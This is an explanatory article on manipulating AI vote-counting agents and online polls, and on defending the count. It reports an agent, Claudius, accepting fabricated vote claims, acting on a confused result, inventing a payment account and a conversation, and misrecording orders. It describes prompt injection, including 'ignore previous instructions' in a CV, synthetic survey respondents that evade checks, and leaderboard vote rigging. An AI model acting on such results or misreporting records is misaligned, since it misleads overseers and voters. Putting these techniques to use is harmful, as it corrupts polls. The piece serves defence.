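# How AI agents that count votes and polls can be manipulated, and how to secure the count

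## What an AI vote counter does and where it can be deceived

An AI vote counter is a program, built around a language model, that collects people's votes or opinions and reports the result. An organiser might use one to run a staff vote over chat, tally an online poll, or summarise public responses to a consultation. The votes usually arrive through an open channel, meaning one that people outside the organiser's control can write to, such as email, chat or a web form. Any of those people can try to distort the count. The program can also get the count wrong even when nobody interferes.

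### The Project Vend vote

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, had the AI model Claude run a snack shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. The customers were Anthropic's staff, who messaged Claudius on Slack and enjoyed tricking it. The organisers wanted to give Claudius a manager, a second AI agent with the title of CEO, and Claudius held a vote on what to call it. An employee named Mihir proposed "Big Dawg". A colleague then told Claudius, without evidence, that their entire part of the company had voted for that name, and Claudius accepted the claim. When the same colleague suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius confused the vote on a name with an election for CEO and announced that Mihir himself had won. The organisers had to take back control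 and install the agent they had already lined up, Seymour Cash.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told a longer version in Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview. One employee proposed the name Jimmy Apples, said he was in touch with Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, and claimed that every Apple employee had voted for his suggestion. Claudius added 164,000 votes for the name. The podcast's host put Anthropic's workforce at about 4,000, so this one claim added about forty times as many votes as Anthropic had employees.

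The two accounts disagree about the ending. Petersson recalls that an employee persuaded Claudius that the vote was for CEO, got his friends to vote for him, held the post and resigned the next day. Anthropic says that Claudius became confused and the organisers intervened. Anthropic's written report is probably more reliable, because Petersson was speaking from memory and could not recall how the name Seymour Cash came about.

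During this phase Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later on Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic does not say which one ran the vote. The company had not trained either model as a shopkeeper and had added no new guardrails or classifiers (filters meant to recognise attacks). The episode shows how an agent without special defences behaved when colleagues tried to fool it, but not how often such an agent fails. Anthropic later let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try to fool it too.

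Vendo, a newer Andon Labs agent, refused a request backed by a trick of this kind. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune tried to break it. One of them forged a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff, and told Vendo to treat the request as officially sanctioned. It is hard to judge how much credit Vendo deserves for refusing, because the article does not identify the model or what the letter requested. The staff had also been requesting firearms and marijuana, which an agent might well refuse even with a genuine letter.

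### Why a model can take a message for an order

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Given some text, it produces a likely continuation, one token at a time. An agent is a language model plus software that lets it act. The model writes a request, such as a web search or a reply to post. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, then the model continues from there and the loop repeats.

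In the first phase of the experiment, Claudius could search the web, change prices at the checkout, talk to customers on Slack and keep notes. Anthropic explained that Claudius needed the notes because the shop's full history would not have fit in its context window, the text a model can process at one time. An agent that counts votes in a long chat thread has the same limit, so the early votes may no longer be in its context window when it announces a winner.

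The agent's instructions are text too. Anthropic's first report on *Project Vend*, from June 2025, reproduces part of Claudius's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. The excerpt opens with "You are the owner of a vending machine." Customers' later messages were added to the same stream of text.

A person could easily tell the shop owner's orders from a customer's chatter, but a language model has no built-in way to do so. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data and only ever predicts the next token. He contrasts this with databases, which for years had a similar weakness that let an attacker type a command into a web form and have the database run it. Programmers fixed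 this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data to the database separately so that it never runs the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent. Developers can train a model to favour their own text, or mark outside text as data, but these measures only make the model less likely to follow instructions hidden in that text.

### The steps of a count

Anthropic blamed the imposter CEO on "a faulty voting procedure". In the same report, it says that one of the changes that helped the shop most was making Claudius follow a procedure, which was to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. Counting votes also involves a procedure, and it helps to write it out.

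1. Fix the question and the voters. The organiser settles the options and draws up the voter roll, the list, fixed before voting, of those entitled to vote.
2. Receive submissions. A submission is one message that comes in through the channel, whether or not it turns out to be a valid vote.
3. Establish who sent each submission, and whether that person is on the roll.
4. Read the choice that the sender made.
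5. Record it as a vote, meaning one eligible voter's choice.
6. Add up the votes.
7. Announce the result.
8. Act on it.

Neither account of the naming vote mentions a voter roll. With one, the 164,000 votes could have been rejected at once, since no Apple employee would have been on it. A roll might not have stopped the "Big Dawg" claim, because the people in question did work at Anthropic and may have been entitled to vote. The failure there was in not establishing who had sent each vote, since the only evidence for a whole department's votes was one person's message. In the "Big Mihir" case, the question changed while voting was under way. Claudius both announced the result and acted on it, so nothing prevented its confusion from giving the business a new head until people stepped in.

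Adding a second agent to supervise the first may not fix the problem. In Project Vend, the supervisor, Seymour Cash, ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, and it approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them.

### Three ways to attack the count

Suppose a company of 40 asks its staff by email whether to hold the weekly meeting on Tuesday or Thursday, and an agent counts the replies.

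In a *sybil attack*, an attacker gains extra weight in a system by taking part under many identities. For example, one employee might send in votes from five invented addresses, each with a plausible name. Each address is a *sybil*, a false identity controlled by someone who already has a vote or should not have one. The attack targets the step that establishes who sent each submission. Reading the messages carefully will not expose it, because each one looks like an ordinary vote.

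*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that in peer-to-peer networks, where computers cooperate without a central server, sybil attacks are always possible unless a central authority vouches for identities. The only exceptions require unrealistic assumptions about how equal the participants' resources are and how well they coordinate. The employer in the example is such an authority because it knows its 40 staff, but someone running an open web poll usually has no list of eligible voters.

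*Prompt injection* is text placed in an AI system's input so that the system follows it as an instruction instead of treating it as data. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the applicant for interview. In the meeting poll, someone might add a line beneath a normal vote, saying that the poll has closed and that the agent should report Thursday as the winner.

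An attacker can manipulate the agent when it reads an email to determine the voter's choice. The possible damage depends on what else the agent can do. If it sees one email at a time and can only return "Tuesday", "Thursday" or "unclear", a malicious email can corrupt only its own reading. If the same agent also records the votes, adds them up and announces the result, one email can override everyone's votes. The attacker doesn't need a false identity or even the right to vote, because an outsider's email can have this effect if the agent reads it before anyone checks the sender against the list of eligible voters.

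An *inflated submission* claims more votes than its sender can show. For example, a member of the accounts team writes that all eleven of them want Thursday, and the agent enters eleven votes. The attack happens when the agent turns a submission into a record. The sender may be a real team member and may even be right about what the other ten want, but those ten have not voted. The "Big Dawg" and Apple claims were both inflated submissions.

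Preventing prompt injection is not enough, because a model immune to it could still accept inflated submissions. The model correctly reads the message as a voter's statement but wrongly treats its claim as true. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's problems came from its training to be helpful, which led it to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. An organiser can block even convincing inflated claims without waiting for a model that is harder to deceive, by counting at most one vote from each verified sender, with exceptions only for proxies the organiser has approved beforehand.

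The "Big Mihir" case is hard to classify under these definitions because accounts of it differ. If Petersson's memory is right, a participant told Claudius that the vote was really about who should be CEO, and Claudius adopted this as the new rule. That would be prompt injection, even though it involved no hidden text or technical skill. If Anthropic's account is right, Claudius confused the two questions largely on its own. Storing the question where neither the voters nor the agent can rewrite it guards against both problems.

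### Lopsided results without an attack

In Petersson's version, the winner also got his friends to vote for him. If those friends were eligible and each voted once, that part was honest campaigning, which can change how people vote or whether they vote, but leaves each vote as one eligible person's own choice. To the agent, campaigning can look just like a sybil attack. In either case, thirty messages might arrive within ten minutes, all for the same option and several in identical words. The agent cannot tell which it is from the wording and timing, so the organiser has to find out whether thirty different people sent the messages. If the agent discards them on suspicion alone, it may disenfranchise thirty voters.

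Sincere votes can also come from an unrepresentative group. Suppose only 12 of the 40 staff answer the email about the meeting, and nine of the 12 work in sales. Their votes are valid and the total is correct, but the agent would be wrong to report that "staff prefer Thursday" when it knows only what 12 people prefer. Deleting sales votes would not fix this. The organiser can report the turnout and who answered, follow up with the people who did not, or choose the respondents by a proper sampling method.

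An agent can also get the count wrong through its own mistakes. In the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius for a time told customers to pay into an account that it had made up. It also invented a conversation about restocking with a Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. Vendo, the agent that turned down the forged letter, had trouble with bookkeeping. Lichtenberg reports that dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it, and that it lost track of several orders and recorded items as procured when they were not. Petersson said the agent does well with a single task but struggles with a hundred in parallel. Counting votes also involves many small tasks in parallel, and Petersson told Latent Space that the naming vote alone ran to hundreds of messages.

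A counting agent with the same weakness could skip a vote, enter one twice or record one that nobody cast. Comparing the record with the original messages would catch these errors, but checking the senders would not, so the organiser has to keep the originals.

### What each kind of exercise needs

How much of this matters depends on what the organiser means to do with the answer.

In a *binding vote*, the result is the decision. The group of voters is fixed, each voter has the same weight, and a handful of false votes can reverse a close result. A binding vote therefore needs protection at every step: a voter roll, a check on each sender, a record that someone can recount, and a pause between announcing the result and acting on it, so that people can object. The agent should not be able to enact the result by itself.

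An *advisory poll* informs a person who then makes the decision. Because that person can discount a strange result, a lighter check on identity may be enough, provided the report states plainly who was able to take part. If the organiser connects the poll to an agent with the power to buy, publish or appoint, the vote is binding, whatever the invitation called it. For example, the vote on a nickname for Claudius, a piece of software, had very low stakes, but it became binding for a while because the agent that counted the votes also acted on the result.

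A *sample survey* estimates what a larger population thinks from the answers of a selected group. Ten false answers among a thousand shift an estimated share by at most about one percentage point, which many surveys can tolerate. A consistent bias in who answers is more dangerous. Posting the survey link publicly ruins the sample even if everyone who follows it is sincere, because the organiser no longer chooses the respondents. Synthetic respondents, which are AI programs that answer surveys while posing as people, also ruin the sample if there is a steady supply of them. Most of the protection should come at the start, when the organiser chooses the respondents and confirms that they are the people answering.

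In a *public consultation*, an authority invites comments on a proposal, often from anyone. It wants reasons and facts, and it does not have to follow the majority. One person who sends two good arguments has done nothing wrong, and a strict identity check may exclude people the proposal affects. The harm comes from a flood of near-identical letters that hides the rare informative one, or from an injected instruction that leads the summarising agent to leave out the objections. The organiser can group duplicates instead of deleting them, report the number of letters separately from the arguments in them, and have a person compare a sample of the originals with the agent's summary.

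## How many false votes change the result, and how the counting rule affects it

Before choosing defences, an organiser can estimate how large an attack would have to be to change the result. The estimate depends on the margin in votes, the price of a false identity and the counting rule. The rule matters because the same false votes affect the result far more under some rules than under others.

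### The margin and the cost of an attack

In a vote between two options, an attacker who adds false votes for the losing side must add one more than the margin to change the winner. Suppose 1,000 honest voters split 520 to 480. The margin is 40, so 41 false votes make the result 521 to 520 for the other side. An attacker who can alter recorded votes needs about half as many, because each altered vote takes one from the winner and gives one to the loser. Changing 21 of the 520 votes makes the result 501 to 499 for the other side.

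Higher turnout makes a result harder to reverse only to the extent that it widens the margin. The same 41 false votes would reverse a result of 50,020 to 49,980, and three would reverse a 21 to 19 vote in a company of 40.

The cost follows from the number of votes:

attack cost = votes needed × price per identity ÷ share of identities accepted

Suppose a plausible email address costs 50 cents and the organiser's checks let through half of the false ones. The attacker needs 82 addresses to get 41 false votes counted, which costs $41. If better checks let through only one address in 20, the attacker needs 820 addresses, which cost $410. These prices are invented, and real ones vary greatly with the kind of identity check.

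The formula is only a rough guide. An attacker can lose more than the price of a rejected identity, because if twenty rejected addresses share a pattern, the organiser may use it to find false votes that were already accepted. The attacker also has to buy spare votes, since nobody knows the margin in advance. If the organiser publishes a running total, however, the attacker can wait until the last hour and buy only the votes still needed. Hiding the total until voting closes makes the attack more expensive at no cost to the organiser.

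The formula also assumes that each identity brings one vote. Inflated submissions and prompt injection can each let one identity count for more than one vote, so making identities expensive achieves little unless the organiser also blocks both.

### When the median is easier to move than the mean

Many polls ask for a score instead of a choice. Suppose 200 people rate the office canteen from 0 to 10. Their mean score is 6, and 60 of them give it 8 or more. An attacker wants the published score to reach 8 and submits only 10s.

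If 200 honest scores average 6, they add up to 1,200. When an attacker adds k false scores of 10, the mean becomes (1,200 + 10k) ÷ (200 + k), which reaches the target of 8 when k is 200. The attacker needs as many false scores as there are honest ones because each false score is two points above the target and the honest scores are on average two points below it.

The median is the middle score when the scores are in order. It reaches 8 once more than half of the scores are 8 or higher. Here 140 honest scores are below 8 and 60 are 8 or higher, so the attacker needs 140 − 60 + 1 = 81 false tens. In this poll, moving the median takes less than half as many false scores as moving the mean, even though people often recommend the median as the safer average.

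The median is even more vulnerable when opinion is divided. If 100 people give the canteen a 2 and the other 100 give it a 10, the mean and the median are both 6, taking the median as the midpoint of the two middle scores. If someone adds one false 10, 101 of the 201 scores are tens, so the median rises to 10, while the mean rises only to 6.02.

The median is much harder to distort than the mean when a submission may state any number. Suppose a poll asks how many dollars per head to spend on a party, and 200 honest answers average $60. A single answer of one million raises the mean to more than $5,000. The median shifts by half a place in the ordered list, which usually changes it very little. Agents that read free text are especially vulnerable because people can type any number. The organiser can set a permitted range beforehand and have ordinary code reject anything outside it. The mean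 and median then compare as they do on any bounded scale.

On a scale with a fixed maximum, an attacker who wants to lift the mean to a target needs n × (target − mean) ÷ (maximum − target) false top scores, where n is the number of honest scores and the mean is their average. The canteen's attacker would need 67 tens to reach 7 but 600 to reach 9. To lift the median to a target, an attacker needs the number of honest scores below the target, minus the number at or above it, plus one. An organiser can run both calculations on last year's results before deciding which average to publish. Publishing the full spread of scores also helps, because the sudden appearance of 81 tens is hard to miss.

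### False replies to opinion polls

Opinion polls often show narrow leads, and language models can now write false replies cheaply. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a synthetic respondent and tested whether the usual quality checks would detect it.

The program has two parts. One reads the survey page, transcribes any audio, describes any pictures and enters the answers, adding reading pauses, mouse movements and typing errors. The other is a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini in the main experiments, which decides what to answer. For each trial, Westwood gave it a new persona, with an age, race, education, income, home state and party drawn at random with census-based odds. The model also kept a record of its earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent with them. Every experiment used the same prompt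 of about 500 words, which contained no advice on particular questions.

Survey companies use attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a certain answer, to catch people who click without reading. Westwood tested the program on 20 of these checks, 300 times each. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. (*This AI mimics humans so perfectly it can corrupt public opinion polls* applied that rate to the study's more than 43,000 evaluations, but the rate covers only the attention checks.) Westwood also tried tasks that are easy for a language model and very hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution. The program declined 97.7% of them, which is consistent with its instructions to imitate human limits.

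To save time, Westwood took most of the answers directly from the language model, without running the part of the program that operates the browser. The pass rate is therefore good evidence that the answers look human, but weak evidence about whether a survey company would detect the program from the way it enters them.

Westwood steered the answers by adding one instruction. Telling the program to favour the Republican party raised the Republican share on a question about the 2028 presidential election from 38.3% to 97.3%, and the opposite instruction lowered it to 1%. The personas kept reporting their assigned party in both cases, so a pollster who checked the sample's balance of Democrats and Republicans would see nothing odd.

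The study's most widely repeated finding is that 10 to 52 false replies could have changed which candidate led in national polls. Westwood calculated these numbers from seven polls taken in the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, with about 1,600 respondents on average, and did not send false replies to any of them. The calculation is again the margin plus one. A lead of three points among 1,600 people is 48 people, so 49 false replies reverse it. Such a lead is within the sampling error of a poll that size, and a careful reader would have treated the race as close either way. Putting the wrong candidate ahead by more than the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 false replies.

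Each completed survey cost Westwood about 5 cents, so generating 52 replies would cost $2.60. Most online polls invite people from a panel, a pool of registered members, so Westwood notes that an attacker would also have to create accounts on the panel and have the company select them. If the company invites one member in 20 to a given poll, the attacker would need about 1,040 accounts to get 52 replies. Westwood considers polls that recruit whoever comes across them online the most exposed, and thinks polls that pick phone numbers or postal addresses at random are probably immune.

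The survey researchers Rothschild, Barari and colleagues argue in their letter *Reply to Westwood* (2026) that completing one survey from a link is much easier than keeping a false member active on a panel, where the company tracks devices, account histories and unusual patterns across surveys. Westwood tested only the easier task. The researchers' main objection is sound, even though one of them works for Prolific, a panel company, another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's study rejected the letter. Their complaint that Westwood withheld his code is only partly fair, because he released the code that generates the answers but withheld the scripts that submit them.

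In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tested for AI agents on real survey panels. They tried 12 detection tests on several AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five tests that agents often failed and people almost never did. The most effective test measured typing rhythm. Another used prompt injection as a defence, hiding an instruction in transparent text that only a machine would read. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests. On the online platforms, the share ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% at a service that recruits through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may be people who pasted in text or looked up answers, so the figures are not an exact count of AI agents.

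The same team invited experts to build agents that could beat the tests. Six agents failed, all built by designers who had not seen the survey. A seventh, whose designer knew every test and could practise on the survey, escaped detection, although it did not attempt one of the five tests. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, against 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody could earn money this way. That is right for fraud, but someone who wants to change a poll isn't trying to profit from the $1, and 52 replies at $6.23 each would cost only about $324. Outsiders usually can't rehearse against the tests if the organiser keeps changing them, and this protects a poll better than the cost does.

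People also submit false survey responses, and a test that detects only machines would miss them. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that a researcher named Litman found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker accounts. He concluded that many apparent bots were people abroad with poor English who wanted the payment. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Natalia Pinzón, who studies the integrity of online surveys, also describes coordinated human fraud as part of a broader problem.

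### Attacks on a chatbot leaderboard

The website Chatbot Arena ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and the gap between two models' ratings predicts how often voters will prefer one to the other. Because the models are unnamed, a fan of one model should not be able to favour it.

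In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed how to identify a model when the site hides its name. Asking the model who it is works well, but the site discards votes where an answer reveals the name. The researchers instead collected 50 answers from each model to each of their prompts and trained a simple classifier on the words the models used. With well-chosen prompts, the classifier recognised the target model more than 95% of the time.

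The researchers then added false votes to an offline copy of the leaderboard built from about 1.7 million real votes. The simulated attacker voted only when it recognised the target, and had to send many prompts before the target came up.

| Change in rank | False votes | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

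About a thousand false votes, a tiny fraction of the total, could change the order near the top. A large total offers little protection because an attacker only has to overcome the gap between neighbouring models. Models that already had many votes were often harder to move. Pushing a third-placed model with about 77,500 votes down one rank took 3,125 false votes, while pushing a first-placed model with about 14,500 votes down to second took 557. The gap to the next model also matters, so the number of votes does not explain the whole difference.

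Huang and colleagues calculate the cost much as above, except that one account may cast several votes. The attacker pays for the accounts, each action and the classifiers. On a site without defences, one account is enough and actions are almost free, so the attack costs the $440 it took to build the classifiers. If the site refused votes on previously used prompts, each new prompt would add about $2.20 because it needs its own classifier. For the move from fifth to fourth, this comes to roughly $700 if every vote needs a new prompt, and nearly $40,000 if every visit does.

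The researchers also tried to identify attackers by their voting patterns. This worked against an attacker who voted at random in contests without the target, but failed against one who copied the public ranking in those contests and so looked like an ordinary visitor. Publishing a slightly altered ranking exposed the copying, but the more the researchers altered it, the less accurate the leaderboard became. The organiser of a one-off vote can deny attackers this information more easily by publishing nothing until voting ends.

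According to Huang and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues (2024) also used model recognition to cast targeted votes, in experiments with about 55,000 votes and fewer than five models. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) deals with the same site. An attacker can also help a model by voting against the rivals just above it, because ratings are relative.

Chatbot Arena's developers learned of the attack in August 2024 and worked with the researchers on defences. The site already had bot protection from Cloudflare, limits on how fast a visitor could vote, and detection of malicious users. By the time the paper appeared, the developers were adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. They knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking. The simulations show what an attack would require if those defences failed. The researchers accept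 that a rich attacker could always hire real people to cast the votes.

### Rules that make extra votes pointless

Another approach is to choose a counting rule that is *false-name-proof*, meaning that no voter ever benefits from casting extra votes under other names. Majority rule is not false-name-proof, since the attacker above won by casting 41 such votes.

*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identifies every voting rule that treats all options alike and under which no voter can gain by casting extra votes or by abstaining. Under each of these rules, there is a fixed probability that the organiser ignores the votes and picks an option at random. Otherwise, the organiser draws two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one, it wins, and if even one voter disagrees, a coin toss decides between the two.

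Suppose a counting rule must give voters no reason to use false names or stay home, and two options, A and B, each have at least one vote. Another vote for A cannot raise A's chance of winning, because an A supporter would then gain by casting it under a false name. It cannot lower A's chance either, because an additional A supporter would then do better to stay home. A's chance is therefore the same with one vote as with a hundred, and the same is true of B. If the rule also treats the options alike, A's chance of winning is one half whether the result is 1 to 1 or 100 to 1.

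Loosening the conditions has not led to an attractive rule. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) proves another impossibility result using a weaker definition of false-name-proofness. It also cites a result by Fioravanti and Massó (2024) for votes that select items from a list. Under their assumptions, which include treating the items alike, only two rules resist false names. One approves an item if anyone votes for it, and the other approves it only if everyone does. Extra identities are useless under these rules only because a single person can already approve any item under the first and block any item under the second.

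These results assume that extra identities are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, let each extra vote cost an amount c, measured as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. For two options they found the rule that follows the votes most closely while still making false votes unprofitable. If both options have votes, the leading one wins with this probability:

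chance of winning = ½ + c × lead, up to a maximum of 1

An extra vote costs c and raises the chance of winning by at most c, so nobody gains by buying one. If winning is worth $100 to a voter and an extra account costs $1, then c is 0.01, and the leader in the 520 to 480 vote wins with probability 90%. A lead of 50 or more makes the win certain. Smaller leads become rare as the number of voters grows, and Wagman and Conitzer prove that the probability of choosing the true majority winner approaches 1.

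The organiser has to set c for the attacker who values winning most, though. If winning is worth $10,000 to someone and an account still costs $1, c falls to 0.0001. The option leading 520 to 480 then has only a 50.4% chance of winning.

The rule also fails when supporters share the cost of extra votes. Wagman and Conitzer give an example with c = 0.15 and a tie at two votes each. If both A supporters cast one extra vote, A's chance rises from 50% to 80%, so each supporter gains 0.30 at a cost of 0.15. A stricter rule can prevent this, but its results reflect voters' preferences less closely. With c = 0.1 and true support for A anywhere between one third and two thirds, the stricter rule picks the minority's option at least 40% of the time in very large votes. Few organisers could persuade their staff to accept that much randomness, so they would do better to keep majority rule and verify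 who is voting.

### Requiring more than a majority

*Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon, 2019) avoids the impossibility result by favoring one option, the status quo. Its voting rule makes it harder for any other option to win, so that sybils cannot force a change that honest voters reject.

Let s be the largest share of the voters who may be sybils. In the worst case they all vote for the change. A majority of the honest voters is half of the remaining share, (1 − s)/2. The organiser should therefore accept the change only if its support is greater than

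s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2

When false votes make up 20% of the total (s = 0.2), a change needs more than 60% of the vote to pass. With 1,000 voters, that is more than 600 votes. At most 200 of those can be false, so more than 400 of the 800 honest voters, a majority, must support the change.

The drawback is that a change becomes harder to pass when the sybils vote for the status quo. All the votes for the change then have to come from honest voters, so it needs more than 600 of their 800 votes, or more than 75%. In general, the change needs more than (1 + s) ÷ (2 − 2s) of the honest votes.

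| Possible share of sybils | Support needed among all votes | Support needed among honest voters if all sybils oppose |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 55.3% |
| 10% | 55% | 61.1% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 92.9% |
| 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% |

A change needs more than the percentage shown to pass, so if sybils make up one third of the voters, they can block any change, even one that all the honest voters want.

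The rule is easier to use when stated as a required lead. If every identity votes, requiring more than (1 + s)/2 of the votes is the same as requiring a lead larger than the number of possible sybils. In the 520 to 480 example, the attacker's 41 false votes produced a lead of one. An organiser who could not rule out 41 sybils would have required a lead of at least 42, so the status quo would have stood.

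To estimate s, the share of voters who are false, Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon suggest drawing voters at random, checking whether each is genuine, and adding a margin of safety. If 10 voters out of 100 are false, the best estimate is 10%, but the true share could plausibly be about 16%, and using that figure raises the threshold from 55% to 58%. The sample helps only if the investigator can tell a false voter from a real one. Reading the voters' messages is unlikely to be enough, given how well Westwood's program passed for human.

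Some votes have no natural status quo, such as a team's vote on a name for a new product, so the organiser would have to choose a default before voting starts. For votes on a number, such as a budget, the same researchers propose ignoring enough of the most extreme answers to cancel the sybils' influence.

Low turnout increases the effect of false votes, because an attacker's identities will all vote and honest people often don't. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, mention a participatory budgeting vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which about 4,800 of some 64,000 eligible voters (7.5%) took part. If an attacker had added 500 sybils, they would have made up less than 1% of the eligible population but cast more than 9% of the votes. The organiser therefore has to measure s against the votes received, not the eligible population.

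Even that does not protect honest voters who stay away. Meir and colleagues give an example with three honest voters, who all prefer the status quo, and two sybils, who want a change. If only one honest voter takes part, the sybils win two to one. Meir and colleagues propose adding imaginary votes for the status quo, and two of these would defeat the change three to two. They prove that when any of the honest voters may be absent, no other rule offers a better balance between safety and the ability to change things. If absences are random, the organiser can add fewer imaginary votes. The drawback is that a small turnout of honest voters may be unable to change anything, so getting absent voters to take part can be as useful as looking for false ones.

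### Quadratic voting and agreement across groups

*Quadratic voting* lets people express how strongly they feel. Each voter receives the same number of credits, and casting v votes on one issue uses v² credits. With 100 credits, a person can cast ten votes on one issue or five on each of four.

Each extra vote on an issue takes more credits than the last, but this limits a voter only if the organiser can tell when two identities belong to the same person. A second identity brings another 100 credits, so its owner can cast 20 votes on one issue with 200 credits, while an honest voter would need 400. An attacker can also spend every sybil's credits on one issue, while honest voters spread theirs across several. If the 520 and 480 voters each cast five votes on that issue, the margin is 200 votes, and 21 sybils with ten votes each overturn it. Under one vote per person, the attacker needed 41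 sybils. Quadratic voting therefore needs a stricter identity check than an ordinary vote.

On the social network X, *Community Notes* volunteers write notes about misleading posts and rate each other's notes. Many favourable ratings alone are not enough to get a note shown to everyone. X's basic method shows it only when people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The software uses past ratings to place raters and notes along a line of opinion. It then models each rating as the sum of an overall average, the rater's general leniency, the note's own helpfulness, and a term for how closely the rater's position matches the note's. Only the note's own helpfulness counts towards showing it, and praise from like-minded people is mostly attributed to the matching term instead.

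In a simplified version of the rule, two opposed groups have 50 raters each, and a note needs approval from more than half of each group. A partisan note has the approval of 45 people in the first group and 5 in the second. Under simple majority rule, it has exactly 50% approval, and one false rating in favor would be enough to pass it. Under the two-group rule, false ratings from the first group don't help. The attacker needs 41 false identities that the software places in the second group, and each needs a history of rating like a member of that group. An attacker can build these histories over time and then use all the identities at once, so the rule makes each useful identity harder to create but doesn't make the attack impossible.

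Blocking a note takes fewer false votes. If 30 people in each group approve of it and 20 object, ten false objections in one group reduce approval there to exactly half, which stops the note. Under simple majority rule, it would take 20. Organised opposition from real people on one side can also block a note, so an accurate note on a bitterly divided subject may never appear.

The method also needs many raters who have rated many things before. The software can't work out the groups from a single vote among 40 staff, and giving either side a veto makes little sense when choosing a meeting day. The method is better suited to a public consultation, where an agent might use it to find proposals supported by people who normally disagree. The organiser should report those proposals as points of agreement, since a proposal can pass this test without being the one most people prefer.

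## Making sure each voter is counted once

An attacker who needs 41 false votes needs 41 identities that the organiser will accept. How hard they are to get depends on what voters have to prove and who confirms it.

### Why someone has to vouch for the voters

Douceur considered a network where computers have no information about one another except the messages they exchange, and one computer must determine how many separate parties the others represent. Without a trusted authority, it can test each identity directly or accept identities vouched for by those it has already accepted.

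A direct test requires each participant to supply something that one party would struggle to supply twice, such as a certain amount of computing within a minute. The test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine to pass, so an attacker with 50 times that machine's power can pass 50 tests in the same minute and count as 50 participants. The tests must also run at the same time, because otherwise the attacker can reuse the same machine for an unlimited number of false identities.

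Requiring existing members to vouch for newcomers does not stop an attacker from using many false identities. If a newcomer needs the support of three members, an attacker who gets three false identities admitted can use them to admit any number of others. Even an attacker with one ordinary machine can do this if honest members run their tests at different times, because the attacker can show a different identity to each group of three.

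The exceptions mentioned earlier therefore apply only when everyone has about equal resources and takes the test at the same time. An open web poll meets neither condition, since its voters don't all take a test at once, and one may have an old phone while another rents a data centre.

An authority that knows the voters, such as an employer, solves only part of the problem. Levine, Shields and Margolin (2006) point out in *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* that Douceur offered no way for the authority to ensure that each person gets only one identity. In practice someone has to check by hand or in person, which can be slow and expensive for a large group. The authority also has to find and cancel lost and stolen identities.

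The table lists the main checks roughly from strongest to weakest, with the two for known groups first. The prices for phone numbers, email addresses and CAPTCHAs (tests such as reCAPTCHA) date from 2013–14.

| Check | What passing it shows | What a false identity takes | Whom it may exclude | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter roll with single-use links | The voter has a link meant for someone on the roll | A stolen link or a false entry on the roll | People missing from the roll | Who voted, and possibly how |
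| Organisational sign-in | The voter controls a staff account | A stolen password or a dishonest administrator | Staff without accounts | Name and time of login |
| Government identity | A state has identified the person | A borrowed, stolen or forged identity | People without papers or a suitable phone | Often name and date of birth |
| Biometric scan | The operator has not enrolled this body before | A person paid to enrol | People far from a scanner or unwilling to use it | Body data, to the operator |
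| Attendance | A person took part at a set time | A person paid to attend | People who are busy or cannot travel | Little beyond presence |
| Anonymous token | A trusted issuer approved someone | A token from a seller or a corrupt issuer | Anyone the issuer excludes | Almost nothing |
| Social vouching | Existing members know the account | A member whom the attacker deceives or pays | Newcomers and people with few contacts | Who knows whom |
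| Payment or stake | The voter has money | The fee, or money tied up for a while | Poorer people | Payment records |
| Phone number | The voter can receive a code | About 14 cents, or less in bulk | People without their own phone | The number |
| Email address | The voter can read a mailbox | About half a cent | Few people | The address |
| CAPTCHA | A person or program solved a puzzle | Less than a tenth of a cent | Some people with disabilities | Often details of the browser |

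### When the organiser knows the group

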